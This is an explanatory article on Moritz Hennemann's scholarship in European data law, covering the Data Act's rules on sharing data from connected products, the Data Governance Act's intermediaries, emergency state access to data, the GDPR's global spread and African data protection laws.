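# Moritz Hennemann on European data law, digital regulation and artificial intelligence

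## Hennemann's career and the laws he writes about

Moritz Hennemann, born in 1985, is a German private-law scholar who writes on how the European Union regulates who may use data, who has to hand it over and when it may leave the EU. Since 1 October 2026 he has been Germany's Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, as beck-aktuell's *Neuer Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2026) reported. The commissioner heads the authority that supervises how federal bodies handle personal data. Hennemann wrote nearly all of his work on data law before taking office, so it has the authority of a professor rather than a regulator.

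Hennemann came to data law through copyright and contract law. The University of Freiburg's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a 2011 doctorate from Freiburg, with a thesis on enforcing copyright on the internet, then work as a corporate lawyer at Hengeler Mueller from September 2014 to March 2016, and a return to Freiburg as a postdoctoral researcher in April 2016. In 2019 he completed his habilitation, the second large thesis that traditionally qualifies a German academic for a professorship. The thesis, published as a book in 2020, is about contract law, particularly how contracts tie people into larger systems of relationships. He held the chair for European and International Information and Data Law at Passau from April 2020 to September 2023. In October 2023 he moved to a Freiburg chair that covers private law and information, media and internet law. In November 2025 he also became a part-time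 judge in a civil division of the Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe.

The common description of him as a Passau professor is therefore out of date. It still appears on an undated University of Passau profile page and in an author note that Mohr Siebeck, the publisher of his habilitation, wrote while he held the Passau chair. "Freiburg professor" may also be outdated, since beck-aktuell refers to Freiburg as the chair he held last.

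The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, elected him commissioner on 25 June 2026 by 391 votes to 122, with 77 abstentions. The CDU/CSU parliamentary group had proposed him (Dachwitz, 2026, *Neuer Bundesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit gewählt*). His term is five years (Kulbatzki, 2026, *Neuer Bundesdatenschutzbeauftragter*). His predecessor, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, gave up the post for health reasons. She also co-edited several of the books below with him and held the Passau chair before him.

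Dachwitz, who writes for the digital-rights outlet netzpolitik.org, reported that Hennemann has a reputation for business-oriented data protection, which treats data as an economic good, and that he had no record of work on freedom of information, the office's other responsibility. At his first press conference, on 6 October, Hennemann said his supervision would be "neither especially hard nor especially lax, but balanced". He also repeated there his predecessor's constitutional objections to a government reform of the intelligence services that would also take oversight powers away from his office, as Dachwitz reported in *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen* (2026). So the reputation may fit his views on commercial data better than his views on state surveillance. His stated priorities are modernising the state within the limits of data protection law, the digital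 sovereignty of Germany and the EU, and early legal assessment of major technological advances, especially AI.

### Commentaries and other books

Much of Hennemann's work consists of article-by-article commentaries on statutes, a format central to German legal practice but less familiar elsewhere. A commentary explains each article in numbered paragraphs, covering its purpose, the meaning of its terms, how it fits with neighbouring provisions, what courts have decided and where scholars disagree. Lawyers can cite a single point by article and paragraph number.

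German law rests mainly on written statutes, so many disputes depend on how a provision is read, and judges and lawyers often open a commentary first. Courts cite commentaries in their judgments but are free to depart from them. The best-known one, a single volume on the German Civil Code that C.H. Beck first published in 1938, served judges and practising lawyers by condensing the case law. A commentary on a new EU regulation can't do this because there is hardly any case law yet. The commentator has to work from the wording, the recitals (the numbered reasons that precede the articles) and the drafting history. The resulting interpretations are closer to proposals, but they have some influence because the first courts to face a question will have them at hand.

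The University of Freiburg's *Publications* (2026) runs to well over a hundred entries. Five books matter most for his account of EU data law:

| Book | Year | Written or edited with | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Governance Act – Handkommentar* | 2023 | Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider | German commentary, 718 pages |
| *Data Act – An Introduction* | 2024 | Gordian Ebner, Benedikt Karsten, Gregor Lienemann, Marie Wienroeder | English introduction, 254 pages |
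| *Data Governance Act – Article-by-Article Commentary* | 2025 | Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider | English version of the 2023 book, 558 pages |
| *Data Act / Data Governance Act – Kommentar*, 2nd edition | 2025 | Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider | German commentary on both acts, 1,456 pages |
| *Datenrecht – Ein Studienbuch* | 2025 | none | German textbook, 342 pages |

Contributors to a commentary divide the articles among themselves, so its title page does not reliably show who holds which view. In the joint commentary of 2025, Hennemann wrote the introduction and the parts on Articles 16 to 38 of the Data Governance Act and on the closing Articles 44 to 50 of the Data Act. He and Lothar Determann wrote on Articles 13 and 41 of the Data Act, which concern unfair contract terms and model contracts. Kai von Lewinski, a colleague from Passau, wrote on Article 14, the first of the rules on emergency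 access. In data protection law, Hennemann has covered the GDPR's transparency and information duties in three editions of another commentary, the first two with Boris Paal.

### Four EU laws

The **General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)** has applied since May 2018 and governs personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person. It binds companies, public authorities and other organisations that process such data, including firms outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it. These organisations need a legal basis for processing the data, such as consent or a contract.

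The **Data Governance Act (DGA)** has applied since September 2023 and concerns voluntary data sharing. It binds organisations that register to collect data for purposes of general interest, and data intermediation services, which are neutral go-betweens for those who have data and those who want it. It also sets conditions for public bodies that let others reuse protected data, but does not require them to allow reuse.

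The **Data Act** has applied since September 2025 and covers both personal and non-personal data. It mainly binds data holders, the firms that control the data recorded by connected products such as cars and harvesters, and it gives users of these products a right to that data. It also requires cloud providers to let customers switch providers.

The **AI Act** dates from 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk, from prohibited uses down to those with few or no duties. It sets duties for the providers who put AI systems on the market and the organisations that use them, and separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. Its rules take effect in stages. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025.

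Dachwitz reported that in October 2026 the EU was still negotiating far-reaching changes to these laws under the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's simplification package.

### Data law as one layered field

Lawyers long treated data almost entirely as a matter of data protection. The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection statute in 1970, but rules for data as an economic resource gained attention mainly with the DGA and the Data Act. Hennemann groups both kinds of rule under the name data law (*Datenrecht*), which covers everything that governs the protection, use, sharing and transfer of data. In *Datenrecht im Ausnahmefall* (von Lewinski, Schröder and Barczak 2025), a collection on data law in exceptional situations, Specht-Riemenschneider and Ruben Schneider work from the same premise and describe the label as common usage. Hennemann adds a map of the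 field in his own contribution to that volume, "Blaulicht und Abschleppwagen auf der Datenautobahn" ("Blue lights and tow trucks on the data motorway").

The essay began as a talk in Passau in November 2024 and keeps a speaker's tone, including jokes about motoring. Hennemann describes data law as layers of regulation that legislators have added one after another. They include the GDPR and open data law (on the reuse of public-sector data), with the DGA and the Data Act on top. There are also sectoral statutes, such as the German law on access to geographical data. The layers complement each other in some places and fit together badly in others, and no European or German code unifies them. Hennemann borrows the legal scholar Heiko Richter's comparison of the field to a crowded picture-book scene in which a child hunts for hidden figures, but remarks that in the picture book you do find everything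 in the end.

This map omits the AI Act. The omission is defensible because the Act mainly regulates AI systems and models, although it also sets quality requirements for the data behind high-risk systems. The essay therefore doesn't show how he would fit AI law into the stack.

Hennemann treats the layers as one field, even though they fit together badly, because of the nature of data. Data is non-rival, meaning that one person's use does not use it up, so a carmaker, a repair shop and a university can all work with the same readings. A single data set can therefore fall under several layers at once, and a single actor can play several roles. A consumer may sell data to one firm and donate it to a research project, and a public authority may both supply data and demand it. A lawyer who looks at one statute at a time will miss how the duties interact. The newer acts also share the aim of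 increasing the use of data, which Hennemann welcomes.

He then orders the field by its rules for data traffic. The first is that people and firms should normally get data by agreement, which he sums up as "Contract is King!" The market is not entirely free, because the law often requires the terms to be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. Data protection law limits the traffic and sometimes stops it. Other rules determine how far data may travel outside the EU, and he finds these to be only a patchwork.

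The tow trucks of the title are ways to get data moving when supply stalls. The strongest is the user's right to data from connected products. Hennemann expects this right to benefit the state indirectly, because if users and the firms they choose also hold copies, an authority can later request the data from more places. He offers no figures for this. His other tow trucks are donated data and open data from the state.

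### Emergency access by the state

Articles 14 and following of the Data Act let public bodies demand data from companies in cases of "exceptional need". Article 15 recognises two such cases. Under letter (a), a body needs the data to respond to a public emergency, such as a natural disaster, a health crisis or a major cybersecurity incident, and cannot get it in time by other means. For example, if a flood has cut roads, a civil protection authority may want to know which are still passable, and carmakers may have the answer in their vehicles' sensor readings. Letter (b) applies outside acute emergencies and covers only non-personal data. The body must lack specific data it needs for a task in the public interest that the law assigns to it, such as producing official statistics, and it must have exhausted every other route, including an offer to buy the data at market rates.

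In the "Blaulicht" essay, Hennemann mainly argues that these articles do not give the state a general right to companies' data. They apply only in exceptional cases and under fairly strict conditions, though he concedes that the wording could support a broad reading of "crisis". He argues that this is not expropriation, because the authority may use the data only for the stated purpose and must erase it afterwards, while the company goes on using its own copy throughout. In his view, the duty to try the market first shows that authorities are still normally expected to buy data rather than demand it.

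Both arguments are sound but limited. The market-first condition he quotes belongs to letter (b), so it is more relevant to the statistics office than to the flood. Non-rivalry means that a company keeps access to its data when it shares them, but the company can still lose the advantage of being the only one to know something. The Data Act addresses that risk with safeguards for trade secrets and a ban on using the data to build a competing product.

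He is more critical of the omission of data intermediation services and data altruism organisations. The DGA created them to move data between parties, and he finds it hard to understand why the emergency rules make no use of them. He approves of letting authorities pass data on to research institutions and statistical offices, while noting that these bodies take on responsibility for its security.

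War is the largest gap in the law he covers. National security and defence remain matters for the member states, so the Data Act's emergency rules do not apply to them. Harald Erkens, a defence ministry official writing in a personal capacity in the same volume, confirms that German law for that case exists but that much of it dates from the Cold War. Hennemann suggests modernising these statutes, perhaps with a data requisition act (*Datenleistungsgesetz*) that would let the state build up the data it needs in peacetime. He gives the idea little more than a sentence and does not say how a peacetime duty to supply data would fit with the priority he otherwise gives to contracts.

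Hennemann proposes a national data code in the medium term to address this untidy body of law as a whole. The code could not change the EU regulations, which apply directly in every member state, but it could gather the related German rules into one statute. He stresses most that drafting it would force legislators to pause and set priorities. They could also remove duplicate standards in the process.

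## Sharing data under the Data Governance Act and the Data Act

Suppose a connected harvester keeps losing power in the field. The farmer wants an independent repair firm to have the sensor readings of engine temperature, vibration and load, but they are on the manufacturer's server. Under the Data Act, the farmer is the user, the manufacturer is the data holder and the repair firm is a third party.

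In *Data Act* (2024), Hennemann, Ebner and colleagues explain the rules for sharing data from connected products. Hennemann wrote the book's general analysis and its chapter on scope. Gregor Lienemann and Marie Wienroeder wrote on Article 4, Benedikt Karsten and Lienemann on Articles 5 to 12, and Karsten alone on Article 13. The book builds on two articles by Hennemann and Björn Steinrötter in the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift* (NJW), a leading German law journal. The first, in 2022, covered the Commission's proposal, and the second, in 2024, covered the final text. The rules below are those of the Act as adopted, before any changes by the Digital Omnibus.

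### A designed market

Economists traditionally justify regulation by pointing to a market failure, such as a dominant firm shutting out its rivals. Hennemann argues, as he and Steinrötter did in 2024, that the Data Act and the DGA go further and design a market. The farmer has the same rights whatever the manufacturer's market share, and so does the owner of a car or a fitness watch. Legislators enable certain actors, above all users and data intermediation services, to trade data, and expect that trade to lead to repair and other follow-on services. Hennemann links this to the economist Mariana Mazzucato's view that governments may shape markets as well as correct them. He adds that the Data Act tackles market failures too, for instance where one firm controls all access to the data.

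If he is right, the Act should be judged by whether people take up their roles in the market it designs, rather than by whether it corrects a market failure. Many of the doubts in the book are about whether users will take up theirs.

### The farmer and the manufacturer

Before the Data Act, a manufacturer that had non-personal engine readings could use them freely, subject to trade secret law. Under Article 4(13), it now needs a contract with the farmer to use them. Hennemann and Steinrötter called this change a "revolution" in 2022, and Lienemann and Wienroeder adopt the word. Even with a contract, the manufacturer may not use the readings to work out the farm's economic situation in ways that could weaken the farm's market position. The recitals mention using a farm's performance data against it when negotiating over its produce, and databases that predict the coming harvest.

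As a result, non-personal data now falls under a stricter rule than personal data. The GDPR offers several legal bases for processing personal data, whereas the contract is the only legal basis for processing the engine readings.

This may not help the farmer much. The contract can come bundled with the purchase of the harvester, so the farmer may sign it without noticing. It may even contain what German commentators call a total buy-out, in which the user sells the manufacturer all rights to use the data. Shortly after the proposal appeared, Hennemann and Lienemann (2022) wrote in *The Data Act* that users would gain "de facto-entitlements" over the data. The 2024 book is more cautious. It finds some attribution of the data to the user but no absolute right comparable to a patent, and it leaves open whether the Act will simply entrench the manufacturer's existing control.

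The farmer can get the readings under Article 4(1). Harvesters placed on the market since 12 September 2026 must give users direct access to the data where relevant and technically feasible. For other machines, the farmer can make a simple electronic request, and the manufacturer must then provide the data free of charge, without undue delay, in a machine-readable format and in the same quality it has itself. Where relevant and feasible, it must do so continuously and in real time. The right covers readings and the metadata needed to interpret them, but not derived information. The farmer can therefore get the vibration data but probably not the manufacturer's wear forecast based on it. The farmer also benefits from asking early, because the manufacturer does not have to store the readings indefinitely.

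The Act does not state clearly whether the farmer may take a copy of the data or only work with it on the manufacturer's server. Lienemann and Wienroeder argue that the farmer may take a copy, because Article 11 mentions a user's right to "obtain a copy of, retrieve, use or access data". They also argue that Article 4(10), which forbids the farmer to use the data to develop a competing harvester, would hardly matter if the data never left the server. They accept access on the server as a possible fallback where a transfer would expose trade secrets.

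Trade secrets are the manufacturer's main defence. The manufacturer decides which data it identifies as secret and can insist on confidentiality measures before releasing anything. If the farmer does not agree to these measures or breaks them, the manufacturer may withhold the secret data. It may refuse outright only in exceptional cases, where serious economic damage is highly likely despite the measures. Lienemann and Wienroeder think this will be virtually impossible to prove. The more realistic risk for the farmer is that the manufacturer labels too much data as secret at the start. The farmer can complain to the competent authority or go to a dispute settlement body, but may not break into the machine's software to get the data.

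### When someone else drives

If an employee drives the harvester, its log records when and where that person worked. This is personal data about someone other than the user, and under Article 4(12) of the Data Act the manufacturer may release it only if there is a valid legal basis under the GDPR. Where the two laws conflict, the GDPR prevails.

According to Lienemann and Wienroeder, the manufacturer risks a fine under the Data Act if it withholds engine data that it wrongly considers personal, and a fine under the GDPR if it hands over personal data that it mistakes for engine data. The farmer also becomes responsible under the GDPR, probably jointly with the manufacturer. It is easier for a farmer who drives alone, because Lienemann and Wienroeder treat the request itself as consent.

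The GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a basis for processing. If the manufacturer's duty under the Data Act counted as one, the manufacturer could release the driver's data without the driver's consent. Matthias Leistner and Lucie Antoine argued strongly for this reading in a 2022 study of the proposal, and Hennemann reports that Specht-Riemenschneider did too. He takes no firm side but considers the question fundamental to how effective the Act will be.

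The final text largely went against them. Recital 7 states that the Act creates no legal basis for access where the user is not the person the data is about. It leaves some room to rely on legitimate interests instead, which requires weighing the interests of everyone involved. Specht-Riemenschneider still defends the broader reading, because Article 4(12) would otherwise do little more than repeat the GDPR. Her reading could yet prevail, since recitals guide interpretation but do not bind courts as the articles do. A cautious manufacturer will nonetheless follow the recital. The book's joint summary calls the unresolved relationship with data protection law "highly unsatisfying" and predicts that it will keep data holders from granting access.

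### From the manufacturer to the repair firm

The farmer can forward the readings or, under Article 5, tell the manufacturer to send them straight to the repair firm. The repair firm has no right of its own, so it gets the readings only if the farmer acts. Hennemann calls this reliance on users "user activation". He compares it to the GDPR's right to data portability, which lets people move their personal data between services and is reputed to be little used.

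The comparison is less worrying for this farmer, since a harvester that fails at harvest time is a good reason to send a request. It is a bigger problem for a repair firm that wants data from ten thousand harvesters to learn how to predict breakdowns. The firm has to persuade each owner, perhaps with a discount. The manufacturer cannot simply sell the firm the whole fleet's non-personal data, because Article 4(14) lets the manufacturer pass such data on only to fulfil its contracts with the users.

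Heike Schweitzer and Axel Metzger object to this control. In their view, generating the data together explains why user and manufacturer should both be able to use it, but not why one should need the other's permission. They and the economist Wolfgang Kerber doubt that user control will promote innovation in repair and similar markets, and think it may even hinder it. Leistner and Antoine, who share Hennemann's view of the Act as market design, also doubt that users will perform the role the Act gives them. Hennemann's description of how the Act works therefore has considerable support. Whether the benefits of user control outweigh its drawbacks is much less settled, and in 2022 he and Steinrötter called for a careful evaluation, including of the economic effects.

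The Act also bars the farmer from using these rights to send data to a gatekeeper, one of the very large platform companies that the EU has designated under its Digital Markets Act. Karsten and Lienemann point out that market power over data can also arise elsewhere, and cite work on agriculture. A powerful machinery group that is not a designated gatekeeper could still receive the data.

Under Article 6, the repair firm may use the readings only for the purposes agreed with the farmer. It must erase them when it no longer needs them for those purposes, unless the farmer agrees otherwise. It also needs the farmer's agreement to pass them on. It may not use them to build a competing harvester, but it may use them to develop a new repair service.

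The book is not quite consistent about exclusive deals. Hennemann writes in general terms that a third party may not stop the user from sharing the data with others, but Karsten and Lienemann note that legislators limited this rule late in the process to users who are consumers. A farmer running a business therefore cannot rely on it if the repair firm asks for exclusivity.

### Payment and contract terms

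The farmer pays nothing for the transfer, but the repair firm may have to pay. Under Article 8, the manufacturer must offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If the repair firm suspects that the manufacturer's partner workshops get better terms, it can make a reasoned request, and the manufacturer must provide information showing that it has not discriminated.

Article 9 of the Data Act lets the manufacturer charge reasonable compensation, including a profit margin. But if the repair firm is a small or medium-sized business, the manufacturer may charge only the direct costs of providing the data, such as formatting and transmission. For larger firms the Act sets no upper limit. Karsten and Lienemann expect that courts and dispute settlement bodies will have to work out what is reasonable, which is difficult because data is often cheap to transmit but commercially valuable afterwards.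 The repair firm can avoid the charge if the farmer requests the data and forwards it, provided the farmer has the technical means.

By this point, one engine fault may have produced four agreements:

| Parties | Agreement | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer and manufacturer | Data licence (Art. 4(13)) | How the manufacturer may use non-personal readings |
| Farmer and manufacturer | Confidentiality agreement, if needed (Art. 4(6)) | How the farmer protects trade secrets |
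| Farmer and repair firm | Data licence (Art. 6(1)) | What the repair firm may use the readings for |
| Repair firm and manufacturer | Access contract (Arts. 8 and 9) | Terms, payment and often confidentiality |

Hennemann calls this the "contractualisation" of data law. It fits his preference for contracts, but he criticises the Act for containing so little contract law. The Act has no detailed rules for the data licence between farmer and manufacturer, on which everything else depends, and it leaves data contracts with consumers to other law. It also lacks rules on which country's law applies, for example when a German farmer buys an American harvester. He also accepts Leistner and Antoine's related criticism that the Act has no rules for networks of many parties whose contracts depend on each other.

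Article 13 fills part of the gap by covering terms on data access and use that one business imposes on another, whatever the size of either business. Some terms are always unfair, such as those that exclude the manufacturer's liability for gross negligence or give it the sole right to decide whether the data meets the contract. Others are presumed unfair unless the manufacturer shows otherwise, such as a term that prevents the farmer from making appropriate use of data they provided. Unfair terms do not bind the farmer. The article does not apply to the price or the main subject of the contract.

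The farmer must also have tried to negotiate. A term counts as imposed only if the other side tried and failed to change it, so, as Karsten reports, a farmer who merely clicks "accept" may lose the protection. The burden of proof is on the manufacturer, but Hennemann and Steinrötter asked in 2022 how anyone is supposed to prove that the other side never tried to negotiate. The test works poorly where it matters most, when the farmer sees no point in arguing with a large manufacturer over standard terms. According to the Act's own recitals, contracts may not be enough in sectors with few manufacturers. The recitals refer to an existing code of conduct for agricultural data and allow for further sector-specific rules.

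### A go-between for many farmers

Data intermediation services could help the repair firm that needs data from ten thousand harvesters. According to the Data Act's recitals, these services are meant to make requests on users' behalf, pool the results, and play an "instrumental role" in making large data sets available for machine learning. The DGA also provides for data cooperatives, whose members can be individuals or small and medium-sized businesses. Farmers could set one up to negotiate for them. Karsten and Lienemann think selling pooled data is more likely to work if users transfer their rights over non-personal data to the service than if they only authorise it to send requests.

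Hennemann (2024) compares the commercial services to Airbnb in *Stellungnahme*, his written opinion of 10 November 2024 for the Bundestag's digital committee. The services match the two sides, who then contract with each other. His account draws on a 2022 NJW article he wrote with von Ditfurth.

Under Article 11 of the DGA, such a service must notify the competent authority. Article 12 requires it to be neutral. It must operate through a separate legal entity and may not use the farmers' data for its own purposes. It must also guard against fraud and abuse and ensure that farmers can still access their data if it becomes insolvent. A harvester manufacturer could therefore set up an intermediary, but only as a separate company that does not exploit the data for the parent.

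The argument for these conditions is that farmers will more readily trust an intermediary that cannot exploit their data. Hennemann supports the aim but sees mostly new duties and hardly any incentives. He makes this complaint about intermediation services generally, and in a passage on services that manage people's consent, he writes that only the "vague hope" remains that strict regulation will build trust. A neutral service may need trust, but it also needs income. Since it cannot profit from the data itself, it has to charge somebody, while a farmer with a single broken harvester can send a request under the Data Act for free.

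The Data Act was an opportunity to improve the services' prospects. Its recitals mention them several times, but Hennemann finds no specific rules or incentives in their favour. Legislators did not adopt a proposal to let the services obtain data at cost, as small businesses do.

The farmer might also want to donate the readings, for instance to researchers who study fuel use. The DGA calls this data altruism. Non-profit organisations that collect donated data can register and use an EU logo, but registration does not ease their obligations under data protection law. Hennemann regrets this and suggests looking for incentives in tax law, public procurement or access to research funding. He also proposes that when organisations use the planned European consent form, its wording should be presumed fair under German law on standard terms.

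### Ten services and a German bill

By 10 November 2024, more than a year after the DGA began to apply, only ten data intermediation services had notified an authority in the EU, and one data altruism organisation had registered. Hennemann took this as a sign that neither had much practical relevance yet and blamed the weak incentives.

He added that missing national laws might explain some of the shortfall, because without them there was no competent authority to notify. This caveat deserves more weight than he gives it, since the Commission had opened proceedings against 18 of the 27 member states, including Germany, for failing to put the necessary arrangements in place. Some services that existed before the DGA also had until September 2025 to comply. The figures show a slow start, but it is unclear from them whether the law was badly designed or most governments had simply not yet implemented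 it.

Germany should have had a law implementing the DGA by 24 September 2023. The bill before the committee in November 2024 named the authorities and set the fines. Hennemann called the bill a solid but basic solution. It created no incentives of its own and did not implement the DGA and the Data Act together, which he would have preferred. He also found some of the fines hard to understand. Running an intermediation service without the required notification would have cost up to €50,000, while failing to name a legal representative could have cost up to €500,000.

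He supported the choice of the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, as supervisor of both intermediation services and altruism organisations. He argued that data protection authorities would have been a poor fit because Article 12 of the DGA is mainly about business conduct and market access, and that giving them the task might have fragmented supervision within Germany. They would still be responsible for breaches of the GDPR, and he warned that their powers could overlap with the agency's. He therefore suggested explicit rules on how the agency should work with the data protection authorities, one of which he now heads.

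## Competition between data laws and the movement of data across borders

If the harvester's manufacturer is American, it may keep the engine readings and the driver's work log on servers in the United States. European and American law may then both apply to the data. In his comparative work, Hennemann studies how legal systems handle data that crosses borders, and why so many countries outside the EU have passed laws that resemble the GDPR.

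### How the GDPR spreads

Legal systems can compete for firms, as US states do when companies choose where to incorporate. A firm has much less choice over which data protection law applies to it, because that often depends on where its customers are. In *Wettbewerb der Datenschutzrechtsordnungen* (2020), Hennemann describes a competition that is mainly over which law other legislators take as their model. He thinks the GDPR has put the EU in an excellent position, and that the EU started and promotes a gradual convergence of data protection laws worldwide.

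Part of the explanation is Article 3 of the GDPR, which covers foreign firms that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A Brazilian online shop that targets German customers has to follow the GDPR when it handles their data, even if it has no office in Europe. Marian Thon argues that Article 3 is an overriding mandatory provision, according to a summary in Conflict of Laws' *RabelsZ issue 1 2020* (2020). On that reading, the shop could not avoid the GDPR by choosing Brazilian law in its contracts. Article 3 does not bind Brazilian legislators, and it makes a similar Brazilian law more likely only indirectly, because exporters that already follow European rules have less reason to oppose one.

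Adequacy decisions put direct pressure on governments. Under Article 45, the European Commission can find that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. Without such a decision, a European firm normally needs other safeguards, such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses, and has to check whether the destination country's law undermines them. A government that wants to spare its exporters this work has a reason to move towards European standards. Hennemann adds that the prospect of a decision gives the EU leverage in free trade negotiations, which it has already used to promote its own approach.

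Schwartz (2019) gives a less one-sided account, based on case studies of Japan and the United States. He agrees that adequacy gave the EU significant leverage, but finds that the EU negotiated with each country and accepted different ways of meeting the requirement. Japan, for example, added special rules for data arriving from the EU instead of rewriting its whole statute, which supports Schwartz's point about flexibility. The Commission adopted its decision on Japan in January 2019, nine days before the EU's trade agreement with Japan took effect, and this timing fits Hennemann's point about trade. A smaller economy may not be able to bargain for the same flexibility.

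The third route is through global firms. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, calls it the "Brussels effect". The EU market is too large for most global firms to give up, and its rules are often the strictest. A firm will apply the European rule worldwide if that costs less than running separate systems for each region. It may then lobby its own government for similar rules, so that domestic competitors bear the same costs. Hennemann published a chapter with Anna Zeiter in 2023 on global firms' compliance and standard-setting.

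Firms can sometimes separate their markets. When the GDPR began to apply in 2018, several American newspapers blocked European readers instead of changing how they handled data. The Brussels effect therefore depends on technology and cost as well as market size.

Hennemann accepts Bradford's account but thinks it omits the part of the EU's advantage that comes from legal instruments, Article 3 of the GDPR and the transfer rules. Krämer, a member of the Commission's legal service writing in a personal capacity, similarly distinguishes laws that attach legal consequences to conduct abroad from the Brussels effect, which is merely factual. The distinction affects how far the EU is responsible for the GDPR's spread. If market forces alone spread the GDPR, the EU could do little about it, but the Commission decides how hard to press a country that wants an adequacy decision.

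These causes are difficult to isolate. Switzerland revised its data protection act in 2020 partly to move closer to the GDPR. But Steiner (2023), in *Zwischen Autonomie und Angleichung*, lists the revision's main aims as adjusting to a revised Council of Europe convention and implementing an EU directive that binds Switzerland through the Schengen system. A Swiss rule that looks like the GDPR may therefore have come from the GDPR, the convention or the directive.

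Hennemann warns the EU not to "abuse" its position by pressing other countries to copy the GDPR extensively. He fears legislative lock-in, because once a country has copied the regulation, its authorities and firms build their routines around it, and a later change could put an adequacy decision at risk. He wants legislators to examine alternatives by comparing what rules achieve and whether they suit the society that adopts them. He suggests that some alternatives might be more innovative or appropriate. This would be hard to test if every country had the same law.

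Others see the spread of the GDPR as a success. Peter Schaar, Germany's federal data protection commissioner from 2003 to 2013, argues in the Humanistische Union's *Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* that hopes for a new global "gold standard" have come true. This may give the GDPR too much credit because, as *Extraterritorial application of the GDPR* points out, its core principles only modestly improve on rules that many European countries had by the 1980s.

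The EU also competes with China, whose growing influence on data governance abroad Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz termed the "Beijing effect" in 2021. Chinese firms supply cables, data centres and surveillance systems, often as part of the Digital Silk Road, and governments in emerging economies want this equipment. Some are also attracted by China's emphasis on state control over data. Chinese influence works largely through infrastructure and technical standards, while the EU's works mainly through market access and legal texts. A country can experience both, for example if it has a statute modelled on the GDPR and a data centre built by Huawei. Hennemann endorses the term and concludes that data policy has to consider dependence on foreign infrastructure.

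### The African test case

Cape Verde and the Seychelles passed Africa's first comprehensive data protection laws at the start of this century. About twenty years later, 36 African countries had one, according to Cottier's review of *African Data Protection Laws, Regulation, Policy, and Practice*, a volume Hennemann co-edited. This makes Africa a good place to study how European law spreads to other countries.

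Boshe, Hennemann and von Meding (2022), in *African Data Protection Laws*, found that African legislators regularly drew inspiration from EU-style legislation, and that the EU actively pushed for this. The African Union and the continent's regional economic communities have also produced instruments, some binding and some not. Hennemann's chapter *African data protection laws and artificial intelligence*, finished in 2021, examines the national laws of Tunisia (2004), Ghana (2012), South Africa (2013), Mauritius (2017) and Kenya (2019). All five generally follow the GDPR or its predecessor, the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive.

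Three of these laws are older than the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, so European influence in Africa can't come from the GDPR alone. Hennemann chose the five countries largely for their high rank in an index of governments' readiness for AI, and they may not be typical of the continent.

The copies are not exact. South Africa's act also protects information about companies, which the GDPR does not. Kenya's act lets a minister require that certain data be processed only on servers in Kenya, for reasons such as the state's strategic interests. The African Union's Malabo Convention of 2014 requires data processing to recognise the rights of local communities as well as individuals.

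Boshe and colleagues question this kind of legal transplantation and favour considering a distinctly African approach. In his chapter, Hennemann suggests that such an approach could add "group privacy", which protects communities as well as individuals, and he links it to *ubuntu*, the idea that a person is a person through other people. Suppose a lender buys anonymous phone data that shows which villages have irregular incomes, and then refuses loans to everyone who lives there. The village is harmed although nobody's personal data has leaked, and an individual right to access or delete one's own data would be of little use. Group privacy could complement individual rights or, in Hennemann's account, replace some of them.

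That last option is risky because a government could invoke the community to override a critic's individual rights. The clause of the Malabo Convention that recognises local communities also recognises "the prerogatives of the State". Hennemann doesn't work out who would speak for the group or how a member could object. His proposal is stronger if it adds to individual rights than if it replaces them.

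He also suggests that the African Union or the regional communities draft model laws for countries to adapt. The regional communities may not be well placed to do this, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms* describes their past influence on national laws as minimal. Boshe and colleagues concede that alternatives to the GDPR are "not easy to take". The benefits of following Europe were also uncertain, since no African country had an adequacy decision when their study appeared in 2022.

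TechCabal's *African data protection laws need more oomph to match GDPR* (2024) starts from the opposite premise, that the GDPR is the benchmark, and finds that even South Africa, Kenya and Botswana need to catch up. It also reports that African countries vary in how well they implement their policies, a problem that a home-grown statute would not solve by itself. Ajuna (2025) is closer to Hennemann. She argues that colonial legacies shaped global privacy law and that its individualistic norms neglect communal African ideas of privacy.

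Legislators have begun to diverge from the European model. The volume that Atuguba Akongburo, Boshe and Dei-Tutu (2024) edited with Hennemann covers hybrid approaches and stricter rules on data sovereignty and data localisation. Some of these restrict the movement of data more than the GDPR does.

### Non-personal data and foreign governments

Data localisation rules keep data within a territory, either by requiring local storage or by making transfers so difficult that local storage is the only realistic choice. In his chapter of CERRE's *Global Governance for the Digital Ecosystems* (2022), Hennemann attributes such rules to protectionism, security concerns and the wish to stop foreign firms from exploiting a country's data. He warns that they can harm competition and would allow them only as an exception. *Exploring International Data Flow Governance* notes that an EU regulation, which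 has applied since May 2019, aims to remove obstacles to the flow of non-personal data within the EU.

The EU is more guarded towards foreign governments. Suppose a European cloud provider with an American parent company stores the harvester's engine readings in Frankfurt, and a US authority orders it to hand them over. The GDPR doesn't protect the readings if they are not personal data. Article 32 of the Data Act therefore requires cloud providers to take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing data where this would conflict with EU or national law.

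A foreign order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. If there is no agreement and compliance could breach European law, the provider may hand over the data only under certain conditions:

- The foreign legal system must require the order to state its reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for example by linking it to particular suspects.
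- A foreign court must be able to review the provider's objection.
- That court must have the power to take account of the interests that European law protects.

Even then, the provider may release only the minimum amount of data the request permits. It must tell the customer first, unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement. Article 31 of the DGA sets similar rules for data intermediation services, data altruism organisations, public bodies and those who reuse protected public-sector data.

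These articles may encourage storage in Europe, because a provider can avoid some conflicts by keeping data out of reach of its foreign affiliates. They do not require such storage or ban ordinary commercial transfers. If a US court insists on the order and the European conditions are not met, the provider has to break one law or the other. Only an agreement between governments can remove that conflict.

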